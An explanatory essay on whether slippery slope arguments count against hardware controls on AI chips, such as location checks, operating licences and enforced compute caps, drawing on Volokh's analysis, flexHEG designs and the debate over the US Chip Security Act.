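# Slippery slope arguments against building control infrastructure, and when they hold for compute caps on AI chips

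## What a slippery slope argument claims, and what a compute cap on a chip is

A slippery slope argument opposes a first step, A, by claiming that it makes other people more likely to bring about a worse outcome, B, later. For example, some gun owners oppose registration because they expect it to lead to confiscation, though a list of guns does them little harm in itself. The argument comes naturally to critics of control infrastructure, meaning lasting equipment, software, data or legal powers that let someone monitor or restrict what others do. A register or camera network can outlast the government that set it up, so critics have to consider unknown future owners.

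Some researchers and legislators want the specialised chips that train AI models to report on how their owners use them, or to restrict that use. One of the more ambitious ideas is a compute cap, a limit on the total calculation used to train one model, enforced by the chips themselves. Supporters think rival states could use a cap to assure each other that neither is training something dangerous. A critic might accept a very high cap and still oppose the hardware, because the same hardware could later enforce a low one.

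### The causal claim and the logical claim

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Volokh (2003) deliberately defines a slippery slope broadly, as any situation in which a decision A, which you might find appealing, materially raises the probability that others will bring about a decision B, which you oppose. A may lead to B through courts or legislatures, through logic or psychology, and in many short steps or one jump. B need not be a more extreme version of A.

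The word "others" matters in that definition because the people deciding on A today usually have no say over B. With AI chips, the two decisions can be years apart, since a chip works for years and a software update can give it new rules. The officials who decide on B may therefore serve a different government from the one that approved A.

An older, logical form of the argument holds that no principled line separates A from B, so anyone who accepts A must also accept B. Volokh quotes the stock reply, that this means refusing "a sound decision today, for fear of having to draw a sound distinction tomorrow". This is a good reply to the logical form, and the distinction is easy to draw for a compute cap because a cap is a number. But it doesn't answer the causal form, which depends on whether other voters, judges and legislators are likely to hold the line, however clear it is. B can pass even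 if A changes the minds of only a minority, provided that minority is the swing vote.

A critic who uses the causal form of the argument has to say what A would change, such as the price of B or people's attitudes to it. Volokh grants that slippage would be unlikely if voters were fully rational, had unlimited time for politics and had orderly preferences, because a B that was unpopular before A would stay unpopular after it. The argument also can't justify rejecting every A that might lead to a harmful B, since societies accept police departments even though some police forces have ended up serving police states.

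### Weighing A against the risk of B

Volokh splits the decision into how much you like A, how much you dislike B, and how likely A is to lead others to support B. Put as arithmetic, A is worth supporting only if

value of A > (p₁ − p₀) × harm of B

where p₀ is the probability of B if A never happens and p₁ is its probability if A goes ahead.

As an illustration, suppose A would do 10 units of good and B would do 100 units of harm. If A raises the probability of B from 5% to 12%, the expected harm rises by 0.07 × 100 = 7 units, and A still leaves you 3 units better off. If A raises the probability to 20%, the expected harm rises by 15 units and you should oppose A, even though B will probably never happen. The break-even point is a rise to 15%.

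A slippery slope argument against A depends on how much A raises the chance of B. Even if a critic persuades everyone that B has a 20% chance after A, the chance might have been 18% anyway, in which case A adds only 2 units of expected harm and is still worth adopting. A can also make B less likely. Volokh notes that some slopes look slippery both ways, and refusing a mild control might make a harsher one more likely after some accident.

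Most real first steps raise the risk of more than one bad outcome, and the expected harms add up. If the same A makes a harm of 100 units 6 percentage points more likely and a harm of 40 units 12 points more likely, the expected harms are 6 and 4.8 units. Either alone would leave A worthwhile, but together they total 10.8 units and outweigh its benefit. This sum assumes that the two harms do not overlap, so a critic who lists the same fear under several names will overcount.

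The test shows which number people disagree about, but it doesn't supply the probabilities. The gap between 12% and 20% is probably smaller than the error in any honest political forecast, which may be one reason people with similar values end up on opposite sides.

### Function creep

People often confuse slippery slopes with function creep, the spread of a system to uses beyond the purpose for which people accepted it. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it more narrowly as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". Each new use looks like a small extension of the existing ones, but eventually the system is doing a different job. Calling something function creep is also a complaint, which Koops thinks is useful because it exposes a change of kind that had looked like a change of degree and calls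 for debate about it.

Slippery slopes and function creep overlap, but they are not the same. If a government cuts a compute cap to a tenth of its old level, the cap still limits training, so this is not function creep, though it may be the B that critics feared. If a location check meant to catch smugglers ends up helping a manufacturer charge different prices in different countries, that is function creep, whether or not anyone predicted it.

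### Why training takes thousands of chips, and how to count the work

The amount of computation in a training run is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A common rule of thumb estimates the total by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. For each parameter and token, the chips do about two operations to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct it. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

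An H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training. At that rate, a single chip would need almost 800 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. About 3,200 of them could do it in 90 days if fast links let them constantly exchange partial results. This is why would-be regulators look at chips rather than algorithms and data, which are much harder to track. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that frontier developers need large numbers of these processors and that the supply chain that makes them is highly concentrated.

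Some laws already set thresholds in FLOP. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold until it was revoked in January 2025. But developers calculated the figures themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which sorts twenty proposed hardware controls by how close they are to working, found that no jurisdiction it examined had an independent technical means of checking the reported figures.

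### How a flexHEG device would work

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposed device that would do the counting itself and could act on the result. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues set out the design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a study for ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research.

The AI chip, its memory and a second processor go inside an enclosure meant to resist tampering even by a state. If somebody breaks in, a detection system wipes the device's secrets, including the private key it uses to sign its statements. In a harsher version, the device blows many microscopic fuses, which permanently disables the AI chip.

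The second processor, called the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read the instructions and data going in and out of the chip, and part of the chip's internal state, so it can keep a record of the chip's work. It signs that record with a key that never leaves the box, so an outsider can confirm that the record came from a genuine device without seeing the model or the training data.

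To count FLOP, the guarantee processor attaches a signed statement of how much computation went into each intermediate result a chip produces, and the next device adds its own share. The chain of statements goes back to the random numbers from which training began, so it gives the total for the finished model. The devices can then reduce these statements to a single claim, for instance that the model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and keep the details private.

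Adding up the receipts is difficult because the same work can be counted twice. Suppose one chip does 5 units of work and sends the result to two others, which each do 2 more units and send their results to a fourth. The true total before the fourth chip does any work is 9, but adding the two receipts it receives gives 14, because both include the first chip's 5. The receipts therefore have to record where the work came from as well as how much there was. Petrie and colleagues also flag the unsolved problem of how to stop a developer from disguising extra computation as training data, though they expect a solution.

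The device described so far only reports. It becomes a control when someone loads a ruleset, which is the set of updatable rules that a flexHEG device enforces on its chip. Under a compute cap, the guarantee processor would block any operation that took a training run past the limit, including merging two partial results that were each below it.

Rules and security fixes go out of date, so the design allows for compulsory updates to the firmware, the low-level software inside the device. Petrie and colleagues give an update every three months as an example. A device that missed its update would stop its chip from running. An update could also shorten or lengthen the interval between updates.

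A device would accept an update only if enough parties named in advance had signed it. Those parties could be the chip's owner alone or a quorum of states. Petrie and Aarne say that different kinds of update could need different signers, and that an update might change the rules for accepting later ones. In that case, whoever can meet the current signature requirement can also change it. The designers propose limits on the signers' power, such as a fixed set of uses that no update could forbid, but the basic device will enforce whatever the authorised signers send it.

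Such hardware would take years to introduce. Petrie and Aarne guess that manufacturers would need one to four years to build it into all the leading chip designs. After that, older chips would remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, counted from when a manufacturer begins serious work.

### What exists and what people have only proposed

Arguments about "chip controls" often mix up four mechanisms that do very different things to a chip's owner.

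Location verification is the mildest and the furthest along. Usually, a server at a known location sends a chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer without moving its key to another machine. Ansari judges that the software version could be built in the near term without new research. He cites an estimate that setting up several dozen servers and running them for several years would cost less than $1 million.

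Part of this is already in use. Nvidia, which sells the chips, also runs Fleet Intelligence, a service in which a program on the customer's servers sends data about the chips to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia describes the program as read-only. On the two newest chip generations, the program also collects signed evidence that nobody has altered the chip's configuration. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, reported that the software was voluntary when it first came out and could not disable a chip. Jacobs doubted that it would do much against smuggling while operators could decline it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out computing power on its chips) outside the United States, and that the service already covered more than 100,000 processors.

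After the announcement, nobody yet knew the starting date, the chips affected or the penalty for refusing, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). It is also unclear how the service will establish location in an audit. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that, before the release, an Nvidia official spoke of estimating location from communication delays. Nvidia's technical account of the finished product does not describe such a measurement.

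Congress may soon go further. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on exported advanced chips, so that officials can tell whether someone has diverted them. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 also accepts periodic on-site audits, so tracking hardware would not be compulsory, according to the passages quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. By early December 2026, the last committee chairman whose approval was needed had agreed to let the bill join the annual defence package, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but it was not yet law.

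With verified claims about compute, the device proves how many FLOP went into a model but prevents nothing. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, though Nvidia built them for finding faults, and a determined owner could probably interfere with them. Ansari also reported in April 2026 that the secure mode on Nvidia's chips did not yet work across several chips at once, so it could not be used to prove anything about a full training run. He classed tamper-resistant counting on the chip as "requires R&D", meaning it is plausible but has no working prototype.

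An operating licence is a time-limited digital permission that a chip needs to do some or all of its work. Designers prefer it to a remote "stop" command because the chip's owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the command, but nobody can block the expiry of a permission. One scheme that Ansari describes would cut a chip to 1% of its performance when the licence ran out. He compares it with Intel On Demand, through which Intel already charges customers to unlock features of their processors. Licensing chip features is therefore an existing commercial practice, but nobody has built a licence system for AI chips that could withstand a hostile government.

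The enforced cap itself comes last. It needs everything that verified claims need, plus a device that can halt the work. So far it has only been proposed. The EU's threshold triggers duties but doesn't stop any computation, and the Chip Security Act concerns where chips are located.

These four may not arrive in order of severity. Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update might be enough to make existing chips require occasional permission from a manufacturer or regulator to keep running. A cap has to track work across thousands of devices, so a crude power to switch chips off could be ready years before a trustworthy way of limiting a single training run. Anyone making a slippery slope argument also needs to specify "A" each time, because someone who opposes location checks for fear of a cap is predicting a different chain of events from someone who opposes a cap for fear of a lower cap.

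### The outcomes that critics fear

Five outcomes can take the place of B. They differ in likelihood and in harm, so each needs its own entry in the test.

- A lower cap. The limit is a number in the ruleset, and the signers could cut it from 10²⁷ to 10²⁵ FLOP in a single update.
- More chips covered. Petrie and colleagues expect flexHEG devices to govern only the most compute-intensive work, but a later government could extend the requirement to small clusters, or to the graphics cards in home computers.
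- Licences for ordinary use. A permission that at first applied only to very large training runs could become a condition of running the chip at all.
- Remote shut-off. Once a chip needs a current licence for everything, the issuer can stop a particular owner's machines by declining to renew. Where a chip has to prove its location before it will run, the operator of the timing servers could do the same by ignoring its signals.
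- Use for commercial or political ends. A manufacturer could hold back performance that customers have already paid for, or a government could cut off a foreign rival or a domestic opponent. Petrie and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a comprehensive global regime "would have significant potential for abuse". In China the suspicion has already attached itself to mere location checks: the country's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia, TRT World reported, about whether they could give the United States a back door into secure systems, which Nvidia denies.

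## The case against building the mechanism

In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, Vipra (2024) argues that governments should not put these controls into chips, even with good safeguards for privacy and security. Vipra, a fellow at the Brazilian law school FGV Direito Rio, expects that effective controls would let a government monitor and shut down any computing it finds inconvenient or dangerous, perhaps easily. If the state favours certain corporations, that could include their competitors' ordinary commercial work. Vipra compares this with facial recognition, which police may adopt to find missing children and soon use for mass surveillance.

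Companies could gain power too. Advocates of chip controls favour temporary licences, which let the seller or a third party decide how customers use chips they have already bought. Vipra points out that digital locks on films and software have tied customers to particular suppliers. Vipra expects licences to hold back new competitors in an AI market that a few firms already dominate, and to restrict the models that companies and universities can train.

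### Powers that outlast their purpose

Vipra also expects the controls to fail at their main purpose. The US government could impose them as a condition of export, since all the most advanced AI chips are made using some American technology. But the more valuable AI is, the more reason China has to make its own chips. India, China and the EU all support RISC-V, an open-source standard for the basic instructions that chips follow, partly to depend less on foreign suppliers. If the countries that the US most wants to restrain stop buying American chips, the controls will bind only the remaining customers, and governments and chip companies would still have their new powers over them.

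In the test for weighing A against B, A would lose much of its value while its expected harm stayed the same. In the earlier illustration, A did 10 units of good and added 7 units of expected harm. If foreign chips cut the good to 3 units, A is no longer worth adopting, even though it is no more likely to lead to B than before.

The strength of Vipra's argument depends largely on why the controls fail. If owners learn to break into the hardware, the government loses its extra powers along with the original one. The argument is strongest when the hardware is still secure but its main target has switched to other suppliers. That had not happened by September 2025, when Huawei and other Chinese competitors were still far behind in quality and scale, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

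Vipra wants people to resist the controls before anyone installs them, because resisting afterwards would be much harder. Programmers can write a free alternative to a locked program, but they can hardly do the same for an advanced chip, because production is enormously expensive and the few companies capable of it guard their designs.

### Control over computing as the greater danger

Other critics wrote in 2023 about rules for AI models, but some of their arguments also apply to chips. According to TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, thought that stopping people from training frontier systems without a permit would take "Orwellian" levels of surveillance. A permit rule does little if developers can break it undetected, so the state has to watch everyone with enough computing power. In *Articles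 by Adam Thierer*, a page of his blog posts, Thierer also worried that policymakers were replacing a hypothetical risk from powerful AI with a very real one, authoritarian control over computation and science.

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Howard warned that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably concentrate power "in unsustainable ways". Lazar, Howard and Narayanan had already argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the history of technology suggests the greatest risk comes from the people who control a technology.

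That view of history bears more on how bad B would be than on how likely it is. Someone who thinks unaccountable control over computing is the worst outcome might reject A even if it adds little to the chance of B. But AI companies control the technology too, and a compute cap would restrain them. A critic who uses this history against a cap has to believe that whoever signs the chips' updates is more dangerous than those companies.

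### Why someone who likes A might vote against it

Volokh argues that a society able to refuse B today may not be able to refuse it tomorrow, because "there's a different 'we' involved." The people who like A and dislike B may be a small group, and others will also have a say in the decision on B.

He shows this by counting votes, and his method is easy to adapt to chips. Suppose a legislature of 100 members needs 55 votes to change the law, because a bare majority usually can't get past all the vetoes. A is a location check on exported AI chips, and B is a licence that every advanced chip needs in order to run. The members rank the options like this:

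| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | No mechanism | Location check | Licence |
| 10 | No mechanism | Licence | Location check |
| 10 (the moderates) | Location check | No mechanism | Licence |
| 48 | Licence | Location check | No mechanism |

If someone proposes licences at the start, they fail with only 48 votes. A location check passes with 58 votes, from the moderates and the 48 members who want licences. Someone then proposes licences again. The ten members in the second row never wanted any mechanism, but they think a check that can't stop a smuggled chip is a waste of money, so they now vote for licences, which pass with 58 votes.

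The moderates have ended up with their last choice, and they can't undo it because repeal needs 55 votes and only 52 members prefer no mechanism to licences. No member has changed their mind. If the moderates had voted against the location check, it would have failed with 48 votes and licences would never have passed. The first vote was therefore a choice between licences and no mechanism, although it seemed to offer the moderates what they wanted.

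The outcome depends on the ten members in the second row. If they preferred a location check to licences, as the 32 do, the second proposal would get only 48 votes and the moderates could safely support A. A moderate therefore needs to know how many of today's opponents of B would support it once A was in place, and nobody has a reliable count for chip controls.

The Chip Security Act would use location checks to help American officials find smuggled chips, but would not let them switch the chips off. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors it, has said he will propose a stricter measure next year, Infobae reported. That measure would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and the processor would have to check its licence before connecting. Legislators who want location checks but not licences may soon have to decide whether to vote for the act, knowing that one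 of its sponsors plans to seek licences next.

### Distrusting a proposal because of its backers

Volokh thinks voters can reasonably take such announcements into account. Most people don't have time to work out whether A is politically stable, but the groups campaigning for it may have a good sense of this. He therefore defends an "ad hominem heuristic": voters who dislike B should presume against A, even if they mildly like it, when a group campaigning for A wants to go on to B. They can drop the presumption if A is very good or B looks especially unlikely to follow.

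Another reason for suspicion is that a successful campaign rarely disbands. It has donors, experience winning over swing voters, and paid staff who want to keep their jobs, so it will probably look for another cause. Legislators who have just seen it win may also think it is stronger than before. Volokh finds the next step more likely when the campaign's leaders already support it, or when the first step is too modest to achieve the group's goals. Both warning signs can apply to location checks. Foster wants licences, and anyone whose real aim is to prevent dangerous training runs will gain little from just knowing where the chips are.

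The obvious objection is that a good control doesn't become a bad one because the wrong people support it. Volokh concedes that the heuristic could make politics nastier, with people spending more time demonising groups and less discussing the merits of their proposals. In *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage*, he adds that people may be tempted to hide their real reason. A legislator who fears B might claim that A is bad in itself, because admitting to wanting the other side to lose sounds petty. He still thinks people who strongly oppose B may use the heuristic.

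The test also shows a weakness in the heuristic. If A's backers want B, their support makes B more likely with or without A. Foster could introduce a licensing bill even if the location bill failed. His plans count against location checks only to the extent that passing the checks would make licences more likely. Judging proposals by their source also works against the critics, since chip sellers have an obvious interest in opposing restrictions.

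### Which mechanisms the slope arguments rely on

Vipra's claim that controls would make shutdowns easy is a cost-lowering slope argument, in which A makes B easier to carry out and so easier to adopt. A government that could already stop a chip would need only a new reason to do it. The comparison with facial recognition shows that one system spread, but without a mechanism, you can't tell from it whether chip controls would too.

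Vipra also observes that when China got around some export controls, many American commentators called for more controls, including some built into the chips. This is an enforcement-need slope, in which people evade one policy (A) and governments adopt stricter measures (B) to enforce it. On this account, the slide has already begun, with export controls as A and chip controls as B.

Thierer's point about surveillance also relies on the need for enforcement. He doesn't explain in the blog post how his broader fear, authoritarian control over computing, would come about. Howard warns that licensing would concentrate power from the start, so his warning isn't a slippery slope argument against licences. It would become one if a critic used it against a location check, and the critic would then have to explain how the check leads to licensing.

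The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, describes a more specific route to kill switches. The Chip Security Act, as introduced, would have officials study further mechanisms, including ways to disable smuggled chips. The Center thinks policymakers could well go on to require kill switches, since researchers at two think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security, had already proposed licences and other controls on chips. The original U.S. House text would also have the Commerce Secretary develop requirements for any further mechanism that the study identified as useful. The bill would thus give officials both knowledge and legal authority, and Volokh treats both as making a later step, such as a kill switch, easier to take. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill expressly does not require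 a kill switch.

### Objections that count even if nothing expands

Nvidia's best-known objection is about security, not a slippery slope. In an August 2025 company post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, chief security officer David Reber Jr. argued that a built-in means of disabling chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The same kinds of processors run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, and a single flaw could endanger all of them. He cited the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found serious flaws. He also compared a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the buyer's parking brake.

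This would count against a kill switch even if no government ever widened its use, because a hacker who gained control of it would ignore the legal limits. In the test, it therefore reduces the value of A itself. Reber's objection is much stronger against operating licences and enforced caps, which have to be able to stop a chip's work, than against location checks. As Transformer noted, checking a chip's location by signal delay needs neither a kill switch nor a back door. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy still sees a danger in location checks, since attackers might use them to find chips in military systems and critical infrastructure.

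The chip industry has also questioned whether the mechanisms would work. John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). But according to Infobae, Foster says that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that they could meet the bill's requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster is right, infeasibility is a weak objection to location checks, though his account doesn't cover tamper-proof counting or an enforced cap.

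Neuffer's other worry was that rushed mandates would undermine global trust in American chips. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, developed this worry in *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. He accepted that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location, but thought a government mandate would suggest "deepening" American control, especially because the bill also raised the possibility of checking what work the chips were doing. Chinese companies could then advertise their products as free of tracking. Flynn hints at a slippery slope but doesn't explain how one step would lead to the next, and the harm he describes is lost customers.

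Trust matters even more for a compute cap, because its main attraction is that rival states could use it to reassure each other. Vipra points out that if the United States imposes the mechanism alone, other countries can't verify that the US isn't also making unmonitored chips or keeping a secret back door into the monitoring. Vipra also cites international relations research finding that states need some trust before they can reach an agreement, so the hardware can't be expected to create that trust. Such a cap might fail to reassure rival states even if nobody ever lowered the limit.

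Foreign distrust also rests partly on a slippery slope argument. A buyer who worries about a location check is probably worried about what Washington could do with it later. Flynn himself calls allies' existing concerns about American technology unfounded, but a seller loses the order if the buyer believes the argument, whether or not it is right. China's regulator questioned Nvidia in the summer of 2025, when Congress had not yet required any mechanism. The regulator cited American AI experts as saying that the chips could already be tracked and shut down remotely, according to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025).

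## The case for building it with limits

Almost every public institution began with a step that someone could have opposed on slippery slope grounds. The US income tax had a top rate of 2% in the 1890s and 91% in the 1950s, yet few people think governments should never have taxed incomes. Sceptics of slippery slope arguments complain, as Volokh describes it, that anyone who accepts one such argument will have to accept the next, and will end up rejecting all government power.

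Since societies accept some risky first steps, such as police forces, a critic has to show that chip controls are riskier than the many such steps that turned out to be tolerable. Pointing to a system that grew isn't enough. Volokh warns that it is often hard to tell whether the first step caused the later one or the later one would have come anyway.

In *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* (2001), the philosopher Enoch argues that slippery slope arguments undermine themselves because they depend on people being bad at drawing some distinctions and keeping to them. If people are bad at this, they will also be bad at telling which distinctions they can keep to, so they will confuse good slippery slope arguments with bad ones. Enoch concludes that people should not use such arguments at all.

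This argument works best against a critic who thinks voters will stop noticing the difference between a high cap and a low one. It has little force in the earlier example of the vote on location checks and licences, where every member could tell the two apart. Enoch's conclusion also depends on how often people would mistake a bad argument for a good one, which is a factual question.

Another reply is that people who can stop now will be able to stop later. Volokh answers that different people may be deciding by then, but he also shows when the reply is sound. Suppose 30% of voters want no mechanism, 40% want chips that only report, and 30% want licences. If both smaller groups prefer reporting to the opposite extreme, the moderates can vote with one group to bring in reporting and with the other to block licences. The reply fails if reporting changes people's attitudes, or if some who wanted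 no mechanism would rather have licences than reporting alone.

### Refusing a control can also lead to a worse one

A slippery slope can also run the other way, so that refusing A makes B more likely. Volokh's example is a backlash from voters who find the opponents of a mild control obstinate. If adopting A cuts the chance of B from 20% to 15%, and B would do 100 units of harm, A prevents 5 units of expected harm on top of any other good it does. This gives opponents of B an extra reason to support A.

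If an AI system helps someone carry out a serious attack, governments may want to restrict large training runs within months. Crude operating licences could be ready long before flexHEG devices. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed early licences of this kind as a precaution for chips exported to places where smuggling is likely. A government that had refused to develop anything more precise might only be able to switch off whole chips.

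But governments could also use precise hardware to impose crude limits. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, imagine a major incident that convinces states that advanced AI is dangerous but leaves them unsure how dangerous. The states might ban all computing jobs above a moderate FLOP threshold, then exempt those they learned were safe. The hardware would make this very broad ban possible, although at first the ban would apply only to new chips, so most of the world's computing power would escape it.

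Export controls are a crude alternative that already exists. CNAS argues that they have to be far-reaching to work, which hurts American chip firms, whereas controls on the chips themselves would let officials target particular users. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, give the example of chips smuggled to China through third countries. The United States might respond by restricting sales to those countries, but it would have less need to if the chips could reliably report where they were.

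O'Gara and colleagues admit that governments might need extremely high confidence in the hardware before relaxing existing controls. Their example also relies on someone being able to deactivate chips that turn up in the wrong country. So the narrow control that would spare the third countries includes a remote shut-off, which is one of the outcomes critics fear.

### Whether governments would impose controls anyway

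Petrie and colleagues think a comprehensive agreement is very unlikely unless major states come to believe that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology. They argue that states that did believe this would probably impose some oversight with or without flexHEG. The hardware could make that oversight less intrusive, since inspectors would not need to see the models.

If governments would impose controls anyway, building the hardware adds little to the probability of control. But this defence only works if those controls would be as strong as the ones the hardware makes possible, and would come as soon. Suppose governments are certain to impose some oversight. Without the hardware, they would demand reports and send inspectors, which does 30 units of harm, but with it they would license every large computer, which does 100. The hardware then adds 70 units of harm, even though it doesn't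 make oversight any more likely.

The hardware also adds harm if it brings in a harmful control sooner. A control that does 10 units of harm a year adds 50 units if it starts five years earlier. But the hardware can be better than the alternative, for instance if the alternative is inspectors who can read everything on a company's computers.

The argument also covers only governments that believe in the danger. A government that doesn't might still use the hardware because it is there, perhaps to protect a favoured company. Suppose there is a 30% chance that governments become convinced, in which case they impose B with or without the hardware. In the other 70% of cases, the hardware raises the chance of B from 2% to 20%. The overall chance of B then rises by 0.7 × 18 = 12.6 percentage points. If B would do 100 units of harm, the hardware adds 12.6 units of expected harm. If it does only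 10 units of good, that is a reason to oppose it, even though its supporters are right about the convinced governments.

### Devices that report but cannot enforce

Proponents can better answer the slippery slope argument if the devices only report. Petrie and colleagues say such devices would give states no new coercive power, and a determined state can already carry out comprehensive surveillance. Aarne and Petrie add that the owner would always know what the device was verifying and could refuse an illegal demand. A government could still make reporting compulsory by law, and they concede that a ready-made system would make some reporting requirements easier to impose.

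Reporting may also be enough for an agreement between rivals. Aarne and Petrie model two blocs that have agreed to limit AI development. Each bloc values keeping the agreement at 1 and winning an AI race at W. If the agreement collapses, there is a probability d of a catastrophe, which is worth nothing to either bloc, and so is losing the race. If there is no catastrophe, the bloc that cheated first wins with probability q. Neither bloc gains by cheating as long as

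W × (1 − d) × q < 1

If W is 1.5 and d is 10%, the agreement is stable when q is below about 74%. Aarne and Petrie expect q to be lower when the chips only report, because a bloc that catches the other cheating can drop its own limits at once. If the chips enforce the limits, the honest bloc must first get around its own hardware while the cheat pulls ahead. They conclude that an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable, if reporting were enough to deal with the risks. The numbers are their assumptions, and the result is sensitive to them. If states valued winning at 2 instead of 1.5, the agreement would be stable only when q was below 56%.

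This would let proponents give up the enforcement that critics fear most. But the two kinds of device are technically similar. Petrie and colleagues say that if a device can check a claim by itself, it can probably also enforce a rule about that claim. Anyone who accepts a reporting device therefore needs to know who can load new rules.

### Limits built into the device

One safeguard is to let owners decline updates. Petrie and colleagues think the best way to avoid chips that force owners to report to an authority is probably to use them only for verification, with no compulsory updates. An owner could then ignore an update that added a cap or a licence requirement. But owners could also ignore security fixes, and nobody could tighten the rules if a new danger appeared. A government could undo this safeguard by legally requiring owners to install the update, or by requiring the next generation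 of chips to accept it automatically.

If updates are compulsory, the protection comes from the states that have to sign them. In the basic arrangement that Aarne and Petrie describe, a few major states or groups of states must all sign an update, so any one of them can block a rule aimed at its own companies. Extending the existing rules would take fewer signatures, such as a majority, so that no state could force concessions from the others by threatening to let every chip's rules expire.

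Aarne and Petrie suggest that any one of several states could sign a chip's operating licence, so the chip would stop only if all of them refused.

These arrangements protect states from each other better than they protect citizens from their own governments, because every signatory might welcome a rule that helped it restrict its own population. The signatories could also agree to change the signature requirement itself. A state that makes its own chips can also escape the arrangement by producing them without the device.

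A baseline ruleset protects owners more directly. When a licence or the main rules expire, it lets the chip keep doing certain kinds of work instead of shutting down. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. Authorities could sign particular jobs as permanently allowed, such as a common scientific simulation or running a certain model with certain safeguards. Petrie and colleagues point out that if the authorities signed the most popular models, most chips that run finished models could operate without a licence. People developing new models would still need one.

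The baseline could also allow any computation on a group of chips too small to be dangerous. The devices would have to confirm that the group was small, and that its outside connection was too slow for it to work as part of a larger one. Petrie and Aarne describe how encryption could help. The operator declares which devices will exchange data, and each device encrypts its output so that only its declared recipients can read it. A device can get the keys it needs from a table it already holds, which requires nobody's approval, or by requesting permission from an outside authority, which could refuse even a small cluster.

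Nobody can correct a permanent guarantee. Petrie and colleagues warn that forcing owners to update a baseline ruleset would be difficult, so any loopholes might stay open. A model that authorities had signed as safe might turn out to be dangerous years later. Because algorithms improve, a cluster that is harmless today may not stay harmless. The designers therefore have good reason to keep the limit adjustable, but whoever can adjust it can also remove the protection.

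David Dalrymple, who came up with the flexHEG idea, originally wanted the rules to restrict future rules, so that no update could make chips report to the authorities. He and his co-authors now think this is probably not feasible, at least in early devices. Engineers would have to define "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely enough for a chip to detect one, and put the definitions in firmware that nobody could change. Even then, the people who set the rules might not choose to limit their own power. Aarne and Petrie also expect a baseline ruleset to be very difficult to build into early devices. The first generation might therefore lack both safeguards that a later government would find hardest to remove.

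Aarne and Petrie would also confine enforcement to specialised AI chips and keep it out of personal communication devices. That would leave nearly everyone unaffected, since O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate by Heim and Pilz that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. But this limit is a policy that governments could change. CNAS already suggests that some limited mechanisms on consumer graphics cards might be useful if the United States restricts their export.

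### The path that the designers sketch

Petrie and colleagues describe how a full flexHEG system might develop from today's chips. In their scenario, companies first adopt better security, partly to protect their models from theft and partly to satisfy US export rules. Governments then require the same design for certain uses, such as data centres in less trusted countries that hold export-controlled models. Later, perhaps after a serious AI incident, major states use the systems already in place to check each other's training runs.

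The checks might begin with the data centres of the leading AI companies, but they would soon have to cover other data centres, where those companies could be running secret projects. Eventually, an international body would probably keep a register of all powerful AI chips, and the factories that make them would need monitoring.

Proponents here concede much of the critics' account of how A could lead to B. Equipment that companies install for security ends up supporting an international regime, and the early steps make the later ones easier. CNAS likewise says that governments need not use the features as soon as they become mandatory, and that having them installed would allow a rapid response to new threats. O'Gara and colleagues want to create tools that governments can choose whether to use. Proponents see this flexibility as a benefit, but a later government with worse aims would have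 the same choice.

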